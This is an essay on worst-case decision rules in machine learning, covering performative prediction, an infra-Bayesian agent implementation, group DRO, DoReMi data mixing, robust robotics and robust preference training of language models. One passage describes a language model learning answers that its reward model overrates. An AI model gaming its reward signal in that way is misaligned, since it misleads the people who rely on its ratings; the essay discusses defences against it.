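Performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, describes the same dependence in machine learning. For example, a bank that deploys a credit-scoring model gives applicants a reason to change their finances, which changes the data for the next model. A performatively stable model is optimal for the data its own deployment produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all models when each is evaluated on the data its own deployment produces. Repeated retraining can lead to a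 stable model, but an optimal one is usually harder to find.

In Newcomb's problem, the stable policy earns $1,000 and the optimal one earns $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is stable because the opaque box is then empty, and taking both is the best response to an empty box. Taking one box is optimal, but it is unstable because the opaque box is then full and, given a full box, the agent would do better to take both.

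Mandal and colleagues extended the framework to reinforcement learning in 2023. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that later work all pursued stable policies, and calls for an algorithm that finds the optimal one. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) reports that recent algorithms find the optimal policy under certain regularity conditions.

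Mandal's own results hold even when the environment responds abruptly to small changes in policy. The learner picks a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. After T rounds, it can reduce the possible gain from small policy changes to order 1/√T, whatever the environment does. But Mandal also gives an example in which, for every mixture, some very different policy would do clearly better in the environments that the mixture produces.

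These methods have robust versions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) lets the ambiguity set depend on the decision. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start from an estimate of how the data respond to each decision and put a KL ball around each estimated distribution. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the method as a way to handle response models that have the wrong form.

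One of Xue and Sun's examples resembles the problem of a seller whose price falls as the quantity offered rises. Suppose that selling q units brings an average price of 100 − q dollars, and that prices are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20. In the worst case within a KL ball of radius 0.5, the average price is $20 lower. Selling 50 units maximizes estimated revenue at $2,500, with a worst case of $1,500. The robust choice is to sell 40 units, with an estimated revenue of $2,400 and a worst case of $1,600.

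Xue and Sun's method also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If Omega is estimated to be right 99 percent of the time, taking one box is the robust choice for every radius below about 4.59. The method needs no infinite utility, because the designer specifies how the contents of the box depend on the policy. Gelb's recipe starts from the same kind of information, but also translates it into a hypothesis that an infra-Bayesian learner can hold alongside others and compare with its experience.

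Other researchers look for robust stable points. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly solves a DRO problem with the ambiguity set that the previous decision produced. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) lets the size of the Wasserstein ball depend on the model as well, and proves convergence if the data respond smoothly enough. This robustness would not help in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes earns $1,000 more against any fixed ambiguity set, so retraining still ends with taking both boxes. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) addresses the separate problem of corrupted training data, with a method that finds an approximately stable policy whose error is proportional to the square root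 of the corruption level.

### An infra-Bayesian agent in code

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning architecture. It handles only problems that have finitely many outcomes and are stateless, meaning that an action never changes the situation in later rounds.

The program stores an infradistribution as a finite list of its extreme points. It can combine hypotheses in a classical mixture, which uses prior weights, or in a Knightian mixture, which pools their lists without weights and leaves the choice to nature. In each round, the agent computes the lower expectation of every policy on a grid, including randomized ones, acts on the policy with the highest, and applies the infra-Bayesian update. As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a belief with a single extreme point, and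 its results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandit problems.

In the experiment on Knightian uncertainty, each of two arms gives a reward of 1 or 0. Before every round, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets each arm's probability of giving 1, keeping the first arm's between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret relative to the better arm in each round is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 a round. The regret of a Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm can reach 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 a round. Over 1,000 rounds, the worst-case total regret is 300 for the infra-Bayesian agent and 500 for the Bayesian one.

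This is a weak test. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were certain of one corner of the allowed range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm. Almost any other rule would lead to the same choice, because the second arm's range is the first arm's shifted up by 0.1. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing. It would keep pulling the second arm even if the first paid more often for a thousand rounds, which Aryal and colleagues defend as the right response to a possibly hostile mechanism.

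For Newcomb's problem, they put $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the opaque box is full with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The average reward is then:

11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The best policy is therefore to take one box if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55 and both boxes if it is below. With a perfect predictor, taking one box earns $10 and taking both earns $1. With a predictor that guesses at random, taking one box earns $5 on average and taking both earns $6. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy.

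The program receives the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, and its model takes the policy as an input. The agent doesn't need to learn anything or use the infinite-utility device. Any planner that compared whole policies by expected reward would make the same choices. Aryal and colleagues discuss causal and evidential decision theory but don't simulate an agent that follows either.

A third experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the 0.7 probability also occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky, while the Bayesian agents assign risky worlds a prior probability. The table shows results for agents that always take the action with the highest value. Regret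 is measured against the best policy for the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trap has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If so, at the median, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the trap once in mostly risky worlds and the worse arm 99 times in mostly safe ones. Judging by the medians, it does better than the Bayesian with a 1 percent prior if more than about 6 percent of worlds are risky. But a Bayesian with a less extreme prior would also be cautious. With these numbers, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10r to an agent that assigns probability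 r to risky worlds, and the other arm is worth 0.3. A Bayesian that knows which arm is which therefore avoids the trap whenever r is above 4 percent.

Aryal and colleagues discuss robust MDPs as related work, but every agent they simulated for comparison was Bayesian. Their results show that worst-case planning can protect an agent from a badly wrong prior, and that it can reduce the agent's reward when the world is safe. Without a robust baseline, the results can't show that an infra-Bayesian agent does better than a robust one. In the experiment on Knightian uncertainty, a robust agent with the same two ranges would also have pulled the second arm every time. A more informative experiment would compare the infra-Bayesian agent with a maximin agent that uses separate updating, on a problem like Ellsberg's urn with the announcement about yellow.

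## What worst-case training has achieved

The infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues chose between two actions in problems with only a few outcomes. Other researchers have applied worst-case objectives on a much larger scale, to image classifiers, simulated robots and language models with billions of parameters. The usual guarantees of DRO and robust MDPs don't apply to these networks, because training a network is not a convex problem and nobody can check that training has found the best solution. Researchers can therefore learn only by experiment whether a worst-case objective still helps.

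### Classifiers that rely on the wrong cue

A network that minimizes its average loss can learn a cue that is usually right, then fail badly on examples where the cue is wrong. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tests whether group DRO prevents this. One of its three datasets, Waterbirds, places photographed birds on new backgrounds, usually water birds on water and land birds on land. A network can then score well by using the background. Each combination of bird type and background is a group, and the smallest, water birds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

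On CelebA, the network classifies hair as blond or dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. On MultiNLI, it predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and the contradictions often contain words such as "never".

At first, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Large networks can fit nearly every training example, so the loss approaches zero in every group and the worst-case objective has almost nothing left to improve. The failures appear only on new examples. Group DRO worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or, for the two image datasets, by penalizing large weights much more heavily. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the worst group on new examples.

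| Dataset | Average loss, full training | Group DRO, full training | Average loss, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Early stopping hurts ordinary training on the image datasets, so comparing the last two columns overstates the benefit of group DRO there. Compared with the best result for ordinary training, group DRO with early stopping gains 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy is one to four points lower than that of ordinary training without early stopping.

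Small groups remain a problem because the network is trained on only a few examples of each. In one Waterbirds experiment, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on the training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the designer chooses. This term allows for sampling error, as the radius of a DRO ball does, and is ten times larger for a group with a hundredth as many examples.

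Later work questioned how much of the gain depends on the worst-case objective. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared carefully tuned ordinary training with group DRO and other specialized methods on domains absent from the training data. No specialized method had a clear advantage on average. An entirely new domain can fall outside group DRO's ambiguity set.

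In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi and colleagues studied the setting group DRO is designed for, in which the groups are known. Giving the groups equal weight, or discarding examples until all groups were the same size, performed competitively with more complicated methods.

Theory suggests why balancing can work. If the losses are convex, the group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under one particular mixture of the groups, the mixture nature would choose. A designer who can guess this mixture can train the network on it in the ordinary way. Equal weights may be a good enough guess when ordinary training neglects a group mainly because it is rare.

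### Choosing training data for language models

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to find such a mixture. A language model learns from domains such as Wikipedia, books and web pages, and its developers have to decide how much of each to include. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, by group DRO. At each step, raise the weight of domains with a high excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss.
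3. Average the weights over the whole run, and train the large model in the ordinary way on data in these proportions.

Subtracting the reference model's loss turns the worst-case loss into a worst-case regret relative to that model. Without the subtraction, the weights would shift toward text that no model can predict well. The update multiplies each domain's weight by the exponential of its excess loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. For example, if two domains have equal weights and excess losses of 0.2 and 0, the first domain's weight rises from 50 to 55 percent in one step.

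DoReMi used small models of 280 million parameters to choose the mix of training data for a model of 8 billion parameters. The small models needed only 8 percent as much computation as the large one. The data came from The Pile, a public collection with 22 domains, and DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11 to 61 percent. The large model's average accuracy on five language tasks rose by 6.5 points, and the model reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its loss fell in all 22 domains, including those that now supplied less data. On a second dataset with eight domains, two rounds of DoReMi produced a mix that performed as well as one that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

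Xie and colleagues didn't use the robust proxy as their final model, and larger proxies performed poorly in that role. The table gives losses per token for models with 1 billion parameters.

| Training method | Average over domains | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, default mixture | 1.87 | 1.94 |
| Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| Ordinary training, DoReMi mixture | 1.83 | 1.92 |

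The proxy model, which was trained to minimize its worst-case excess loss, did worse than the ordinary model in all 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because the proxy rescales the loss from each domain instead of sampling some domains more often. The proxy with 1 billion parameters produced a quite different mixture from the smaller one and gave the largest increase to a different web collection. Both mixtures improved the 8-billion-parameter model, so part of the gain may come from The Pile's default proportions being easy to beat.

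Later tests of DoReMi gave mixed results. In a comparison at 1 billion parameters, *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* illustrates the difficulty of reusing DoReMi's weights.

 The 2023 study found that the published weights "do not perform as published", possibly because it split text into tokens differently.

*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compared DoReMi with the sampling proportions of OLMo, an open family of language models. At the largest compute budget, OLMo's proportions gave a lower loss on four of five tests, and the two methods nearly tied on the fifth. The study also ran a "uniform" version of DoReMi, which had a loss of 3.74 on a programming test, compared with 1.20 for the "proportional" version. These names appear to refer to the reference mixture. If so, DoReMi's results depend heavily on which reference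 mixture the designer chooses.

Other comparisons favour DoReMi slightly. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), a small model averaged 36.5 percent on nine tests with DoReMi and 35.4 percent with equal weights, but another method that adjusts weights according to losses reached 37.2 percent. *DataFlex* (2026) reports that DoReMi lowered the loss of a model with 3 billion parameters from 3.409 to 3.358. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25 percent, rose from 25.17 to 25.62 percent, which means little because both scores are so close to guessing.

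Many later methods dropped the worst-case objective. DoReMi has to start again whenever the model or the set of domains changes (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*). A newer approach trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts the loss from the mixture, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The Allen Institute for AI used this approach for its released 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The method minimizes the average loss over all test tasks, so an improvement on one task can make up for a worse result on another (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026, *Olmix*).

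*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) applies group DRO to the tasks the model should learn instead of the domains that supply its data. The method gives more weight to tasks whose loss is falling slowly relative to its size, then favours data that help with those tasks. Fan and colleagues report that it outperformed competing methods on six reasoning tests, with models of 125 million and 700 million parameters. GRAPE needs about 15 percent more gradient computation and 25 percent more memory.

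DoReMi's update rule has also been used to train released models. In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) removed parts of a 7-billion-parameter model to make versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, then trained these further. The rule gave more weight to domains where the smaller model's loss was still above a target. The 2.7-billion version averaged 56.7 percent on a set of standard tests, against 55.7 percent for a slightly larger open model trained from scratch on 20 times as much text. Much of this advantage may come from starting with a stronger model.

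*DRPruning* (2024) isolates the effect of DRO in a similar setting. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, plain DRO lowered scores on downstream tasks by 0.26 points, while a version that adjusts its own settings during training raised them by 0.95. Sheared LLaMA came from an academic group. Large commercial laboratories publish few details of how they train their models, so it's unclear from public documents whether they use such methods.

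### Simulated robots

Engineers often train robots in simulation, where friction, masses and forces differ from those in the physical world. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats these differences as extra forces. One network controls the robot, and a second learns to apply the forces that most reduce the first network's reward. In the paper's experiments, robots trained this way coped better with changes between training and testing.

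Training with this method was also hard because each network had to adapt to another that kept changing. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence from later work that training can be unstable and fail to converge even in simple linear problems.

The main alternative is domain randomization, which draws the simulator's parameters at random during training and maximizes the average reward. In the pump example, suppose the breakdown probability of a fast-running pump is fixed but unknown, with every value from 0.05 to 0.10 equally likely. Always running fast is then worth $60.06 on average, and always running slowly is worth $60. A policy trained with domain randomization would run the pump fast, which is worth six cents more on average but only $52.63 in the worst case. A maximin policy would run it slowly.

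In practice, domain randomization often has a better worst case than adversarial training. *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark of simulated robots, found that domain randomization had the higher worst-case reward in every task except three, in which the robots run, hop or walk. An average over many simulators is easier to optimize than a contest between two networks, and this can outweigh the advantage of training for the worst case directly.

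Better optimization can restore that advantage. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) introduced M2TD3, an algorithm that trains for the worst simulator parameters in a given range. In the RRLS tests, M2TD3 scored better than the ordinary algorithm it builds on, both in the worst case and on average.

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) presents a method that alternates between solving an ordinary problem with fixed dynamics and searching for the dynamics that are worst for the resulting policy. The policy therefore never trains against an opponent that is also changing. One version achieved about twice M2TD3's normalized worst-case score on average, although the method performed poorly on a four-legged robot.

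These worst-case scores come from testing each policy on a grid of simulator parameters. A policy may do worse between the grid points, and the scores don't cover disturbances that the parameters can't represent. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader benchmark, with more than 60 tasks, that can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment.

Gu and colleagues conclude that both ordinary and robust methods often perform poorly, even when only one part of the system is disturbed. In their tests, ordinary algorithms did much worse as random noise increased, especially if the noise appeared only after training. A robust algorithm designed for changing dynamics also did much worse when gravity, wind or the robot's shape varied. But one algorithm for safety-constrained tasks did better when it trained with disturbances. Gu and colleagues usually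 measured performance in the original environment, so their results don't directly test the worst-case guarantee.

### When ordinary training is already robust

Some methods solve a robust problem without an explicit opponent. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, which encourages exploration. For a single decision, it maximizes E_π[r] + H(π), where π(a) is the probability of action a, r is the reward, and H(π) is the entropy, the average of −log π(a). *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that this is equivalent to a robust problem in which an opponent can change the rewards.

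To see why, let nature subtract an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each of n actions. A negative amount raises the reward. Nature's budget requires the average of exp(Δ(a)) over the actions to be at most 1, so it can lower some rewards only if it raises others. For any such choice:

E_π[r − Δ] ≥ E_π[r] + H(π) − log n

The inequality holds because the gap between the two sides is at least the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to exp(Δ), which is never negative. Nature makes the gap zero by choosing Δ(a) = log(n × π(a)), which lowers the rewards of the actions the agent takes most often. The worst-case reward is therefore the maximum-entropy objective minus a constant, so the same policy maximizes both.

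Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0. If the agent always takes the first, nature can lower its reward by log 2, or 0.69, which leaves 0.31. The maximum-entropy policy takes the first action 73 percent of the time. Nature's best response makes both actions worth 0.62, so this policy guarantees twice the reward.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) uses a similar proof for changes that also depend on the next state. These results give an existing method a worst-case interpretation, but the entropy bonus determines the ambiguity set, which may not match the disturbances the designer cares about. Gu and colleagues included a maximum-entropy method among the ordinary algorithms they tested with noisy observations and actions.

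The 2019 paper also proves a converse, that for any set of possible reward functions, some single reward function makes maximum-entropy learning produce a robust policy. But the proof constructs this function from the robust policy, so a designer would have to solve the robust problem first.

### Preferences and reasoning in language models

After training a language model on text, developers often train it further on human preferences. In one common method, a reward model predicts how people would rate an answer, and the language model learns to give answers with high predicted ratings. It may then learn to give answers that the reward model overrates.

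*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one defence, which is to train several reward models and use the lowest rating. Suppose three models rate one answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and another 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first answer has the higher average, but the method prefers the second because its lowest rating is higher. Taking the minimum prevents overrating as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. If the 0.1 is a mistake, though, the method rejects a good answer. A milder version takes the average rating and subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the models.

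Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and trains on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts a Wasserstein or KL ball around the preference data. It reports that ordinary DPO does worse when test preferences differ from training preferences, and that both robust versions do better. Training the model and an opponent in turns is unstable at this scale, so the paper derives simpler training procedures.

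The study also proves that, for a simple class of models, the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual statistical rate of n^(−1/2).

Other designs change what the ambiguity set covers. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) concentrates the worst case on the answers most relevant to human preferences, which limits how far nature can move towards implausible data. *TPO* (2026) covers combined changes in the groups of people who give preferences, the prompts and the preferences themselves.

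Robust methods have also improved reasoning, where a program can often check the answer. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) give more weight to the parts of an answer with high losses. This raised scores by 4.4 points on a mathematics test and 2.7 points on a programming test, compared with the same method without DRO.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort mathematics questions into groups by how often the model solves them, and regroup them as the model improves. They tested two methods separately. One gives more weight to questions in groups with high losses. The other lets the model attempt some questions more often than others without changing the average number of attempts. The table shows the percentage of test questions for which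 at least one of eight answers was right.

| Parameters | Ordinary method | More weight on high-loss groups | Attempts moved between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Both methods gain five to seven points. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which can overstate performance when scores fluctuate. In a separate test of the first method, accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.9 to 39.6 percent.

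These experiments use a less strict worst case than the theory does. Panaganti and colleagues replace the highest group loss with a smooth approximation that gives every group some weight. Up to a constant, this approximation is the KL-penalty formula from DRO applied to the groups.

The loss also doesn't measure how often the model fails. The underlying algorithm scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same question. If all the answers are wrong, every relative score is zero, and the question adds nothing to the loss except a penalty for drifting from the original model. The group with the highest loss may therefore not be the one with the most errors. Moving attempts between groups worked about as well as reweighting, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from directing computation to questions the model can learn from.

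### How far practice is from the theory

Worst-case objectives helped most when designers could name in advance the groups that ordinary training would neglect, such as images of water birds on land. The gains were large, but balancing the data can produce similar ones. In DoReMi, the worst-case objective was useful for choosing training data, but ordinary training produced a better model than worst-case training did. In simulated robotics, results depended as much on how well an algorithm could find and train against the worst case as on whether it used a worst-case objective.

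The theorems make strong assumptions that these networks don't satisfy. For example, Fan and colleagues prove that GRAPE converges if the losses are strongly convex, and acknowledge that the losses of language models are not. Many of the methods also soften the minimum by smoothing it, penalizing disagreement or mixing in an average. This resembles Ellsberg's compromise between a best estimate and the worst case. It gives up part of the maximin guarantee for better ordinary performance or more stable training.

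In all these experiments, the designer also fixed the ambiguity set, or the rule for forming it, before training. The results are evidence about maximin with a chosen set, but they don't show whether a large network could learn which credal sets are true of its environment, as infra-Bayesian theory requires.

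## What separate development shows about infra-Bayesianism

The engineers who trained classifiers, robots and language models on worst-case objectives took the maximin rule from DRO, robust control and game theory. Appel and Kosoy arrived at it while studying idealized agents for AI alignment. An admirer of infra-Bayesianism can argue that the idea must be sound if people with such different aims reached it separately, while a sceptic can argue that the alignment researchers added nothing because practitioners already had it. Both arguments depend on how much each group knew about the other's work.

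### Where the rule came from

Maximin began in the theory of zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved the central theorem in 1928. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald applied maximin to the choice of statistical procedures, which he treated as a game against nature. Under his rule, a statistician without a known prior should pick the procedure with the smallest maximum expected loss. Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose 1989 axioms brought the rule into economics, cited Wald as a forerunner.

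Operations researchers came to the rule through practical problems. Scarf's 1958 newsvendor problem involved a single decision. In 1973 Jay Satia and Roy Lave studied MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities, and Grand-Clément dates robust MDPs from their paper. They gave methods for planning under the worst and the best transition probabilities, and also considered a Bayesian version. The field became active only in the mid-2000s. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the theory of the robust Bellman equation for rectangular sets. Iyengar took the term "rectangularity" from the economists Epstein and Schneider, so economists and engineers were already reading each other's work.

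Kosoy started from forecasting, working before 2020 on "incomplete models", in which a hypothesis is a closed convex set of distributions over sequences of observations. Given a list of such sets, Kosoy's forecaster makes predictions that converge to every set that contains the true distribution. A forecaster takes no actions, so it doesn't need maximin. Appel and Kosoy adopted maximin when they wanted an agent that acts. In their first article, they justified it only briefly, on the grounds that the agent has no probabilities for the environments in a set and so might as well prepare for the worst one.

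Kosoy told AXRP in 2021 that when the idea for infra-Bayesianism came, Kosoy had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability, the general theory of reasoning with sets of distributions, but by 2021 Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as built on that theory. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy named decision theorists and economists as the main users of imprecise probability. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper instead starts from robust MDPs and cites earlier work on learning in them.

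Few researchers outside alignment have cited infra-Bayesianism in return. Liu and colleagues discuss Appel and Kosoy's regret bound, partly to explain why it does not apply to their games. Grand-Clément's notes of November 2026 have a chapter on models related to robust MDPs, such as stochastic games, multi-objective problems and risk-averse MDPs. Grand-Clément does not claim the notes are exhaustive, but the chapter omits infra-Bayesianism, even though a crisp supra-MDP is a robust MDP under another name.

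The vocabulary is one likely reason. Appel and Kosoy published their first articles on the forum LessWrong, whose infra-Bayesianism topic page lists nearly 70 posts up to December 2025. At least ten of these posts introduce the same basics. In 2023, someone offered a $500 prize for an explanation in the language of game theory.

### How much the agreement proves

The argument that separate development shows the idea was sound has three premises: that the researchers worked independently, that they reached the same idea, and that such agreement is evidence that an idea is right.

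A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether the fields developed independently. Suppose that a field would adopt maximin with probability 0.9 if it were the right rule for unknown probabilities, and that three fields have adopted it. The table shows how much this should change the view of someone who started undecided.

| Chance that a field adopts the rule even if it is wrong | Fields that count as independent | Factor by which the odds rise | Belief that the rule is right |
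|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 27 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.4 | 59% |

The numbers are invented, but the history fits the lower rows better than the top one. Statistics, economics and operations research all drew on the theory of zero-sum games and borrowed from one another. Kosoy's work is closer to independent, though someone who has vaguely heard of an idea can still be influenced by it.

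There is also a mathematical reason to expect agreement whether or not the rule is right. Suppose someone wants to score uncertain payoffs with a single number and asks for four properties:

1. Raising a payoff never lowers its score.
2. Adding a fixed amount to a payoff adds that amount to the score.
3. Doubling a payoff doubles the score.
4. The average of two payoffs scores at least the average of their scores, so hedging never hurts.

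Every score with these properties is a lower expectation over some credal set, by the same duality that links infradistributions to expectation rules.

The economists' axioms for maximin and the axioms for coherent risk measures in finance lead to the same formula because they require much the same four properties. Even Ellsberg's compromise between a best estimate and the worst case has all four, so it is maximin over a smaller set. A formula that covers so many attitudes to uncertainty will turn up often, so its recurrence doesn't show that an agent ought to have the four properties, or how large the agent's set should be.

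Computational convenience also favors maximin. Rectangular sets make maximin tractable, but generally not minimax regret, because the regret benchmark depends on the transition probabilities in every state at once. Researchers who need to compute an answer will therefore tend to choose maximin over minimax regret, even if both are equally reasonable.

The second premise, that everyone reached the same idea, is truer of the formula than of its purpose. Economists often use maximin to describe how people choose, whether or not that is a good way to choose. Engineers use the set as a safety margin around an estimate. For Kosoy, a credal set is a hypothesis that can be true even though the agent can't model the whole world. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* motivates this with theorems showing that no prior can treat every environment as possible.

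Even within AI safety, the same formula served two purposes. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter published a design for a pessimistic agent that maximizes its worst-case expected reward over a set of likely world models. When Cohen remarked on the resemblance to infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy replied that the two were very different. Cohen and Hutter assume realizability and use pessimism to keep the agent from causing unprecedented events, whereas infra-Bayesianism drops realizability and sets aside the problem of irreversible mistakes. Cohen answered that the two agents still choose their actions in a similar way, and Kosoy agreed that it might be possible to merge the theories.

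A closer match appeared in work on learning in 2020, the year of Appel and Kosoy's first articles, when Tian and colleagues also measured regret against the maximin value. Kosoy later pointed out that their result can be read as a regret bound for the infra-Bayesian version of an MDP. Tian and colleagues also had a similar purpose, since their learner faces a hidden opponent, which is a part of the world it can't model. But their proof that the hindsight benchmark is out of reach is a better reason to use the maximin value than two groups having chosen it.

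The maximin rule's guarantee holds however the rule was developed. Whether the guarantee justifies worse performance in ordinary conditions is still an open question, and the fields disagree about it. Many people who train large networks use a softened version of the minimum, and economists have developed a family of milder rules. The fact that several fields arrived at maximin separately is therefore only weak evidence for it. It is somewhat better evidence that unreliable models are a serious problem, because people kept meeting that problem in different kinds of work.

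### What infra-Bayesianism added

The sceptic argues that infra-Bayesianism added nothing to practice, because practitioners got their worst-case methods without it and nobody uses its distinctive parts. These premises can also be checked.

The dates support the first premise. Adversarial training for simulated robots dates from 2017 and group DRO for neural networks from 2019, both before Appel and Kosoy's first articles, and later methods such as DoReMi build on group DRO. The second premise is nearly true. Infra-Bayesianism's distinctive parts are the prior over credal sets, the update that keeps track of payoffs in other branches, and the treatment of wrong predictions as contradictions. Aryal and colleagues implemented some of this, but only for small problems without states. As of late 2026, there is no sign that infra-Bayesianism has improved a large trained system.

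Kosoy told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism's main novelty was the connection between imprecise probability and reinforcement learning. That claim is too strong when stated so broadly, because Satia and Lave had combined sets of probabilities with sequential decisions in 1973, and Lim, Xu and Mannor had studied how to learn in robust MDPs in 2013.

A narrower claim holds up better, which is that Appel and Kosoy's learner can find out for itself which sets to rely on.

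Two of their examples show why this could matter. A self-driving car senses only the area around it, and the kinds of objects that enter that area vary by day and district. An automated investor faces traders who study its past behaviour and try to profit from it. Nobody could say in advance how large a ball around an estimate would have to be to cover either case.

### Could a Bayesian agent do the same?

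One argument for infra-Bayesianism is that a Bayesian learner has trouble when only some of the world is predictable, as in Kosoy's example of a sequence where every second bit is zero and the others are arbitrary. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* cites a 2011 paper by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane on how Solomonoff induction handles this kind of sequence. Solomonoff induction is an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. They proved that its normalized form, whose predicted probabilities sum to one, learns any computable pattern within an otherwise unstructured sequence, but the unnormalized form can fail on very simple patterns.

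So a Bayesian method can find the regular bits without credal sets. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and the theorem covers only prediction. When an agent's actions can change what it observes, the guarantees for ordinary learners become much weaker.

The same review gives an example in which the agent always has a good action and a bad one. Say the bad action gives a loss of 1 and the good one a loss of 0. All the agent's hypotheses treat the observations as independent draws whose probabilities depend only on the action. Consider a policy that takes the bad action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the good action when the pattern breaks. Under any of the agent's hypotheses the pattern soon breaks, and the policy takes the bad action at most about 2.2 times on average. By the usual standard it has learned its hypothesis class.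 Yet in a world where the observations always alternate, it loses 1 in every round forever. Adding the alternating world to the class doesn't solve the problem, because another policy can have the same flaw for a different pattern.

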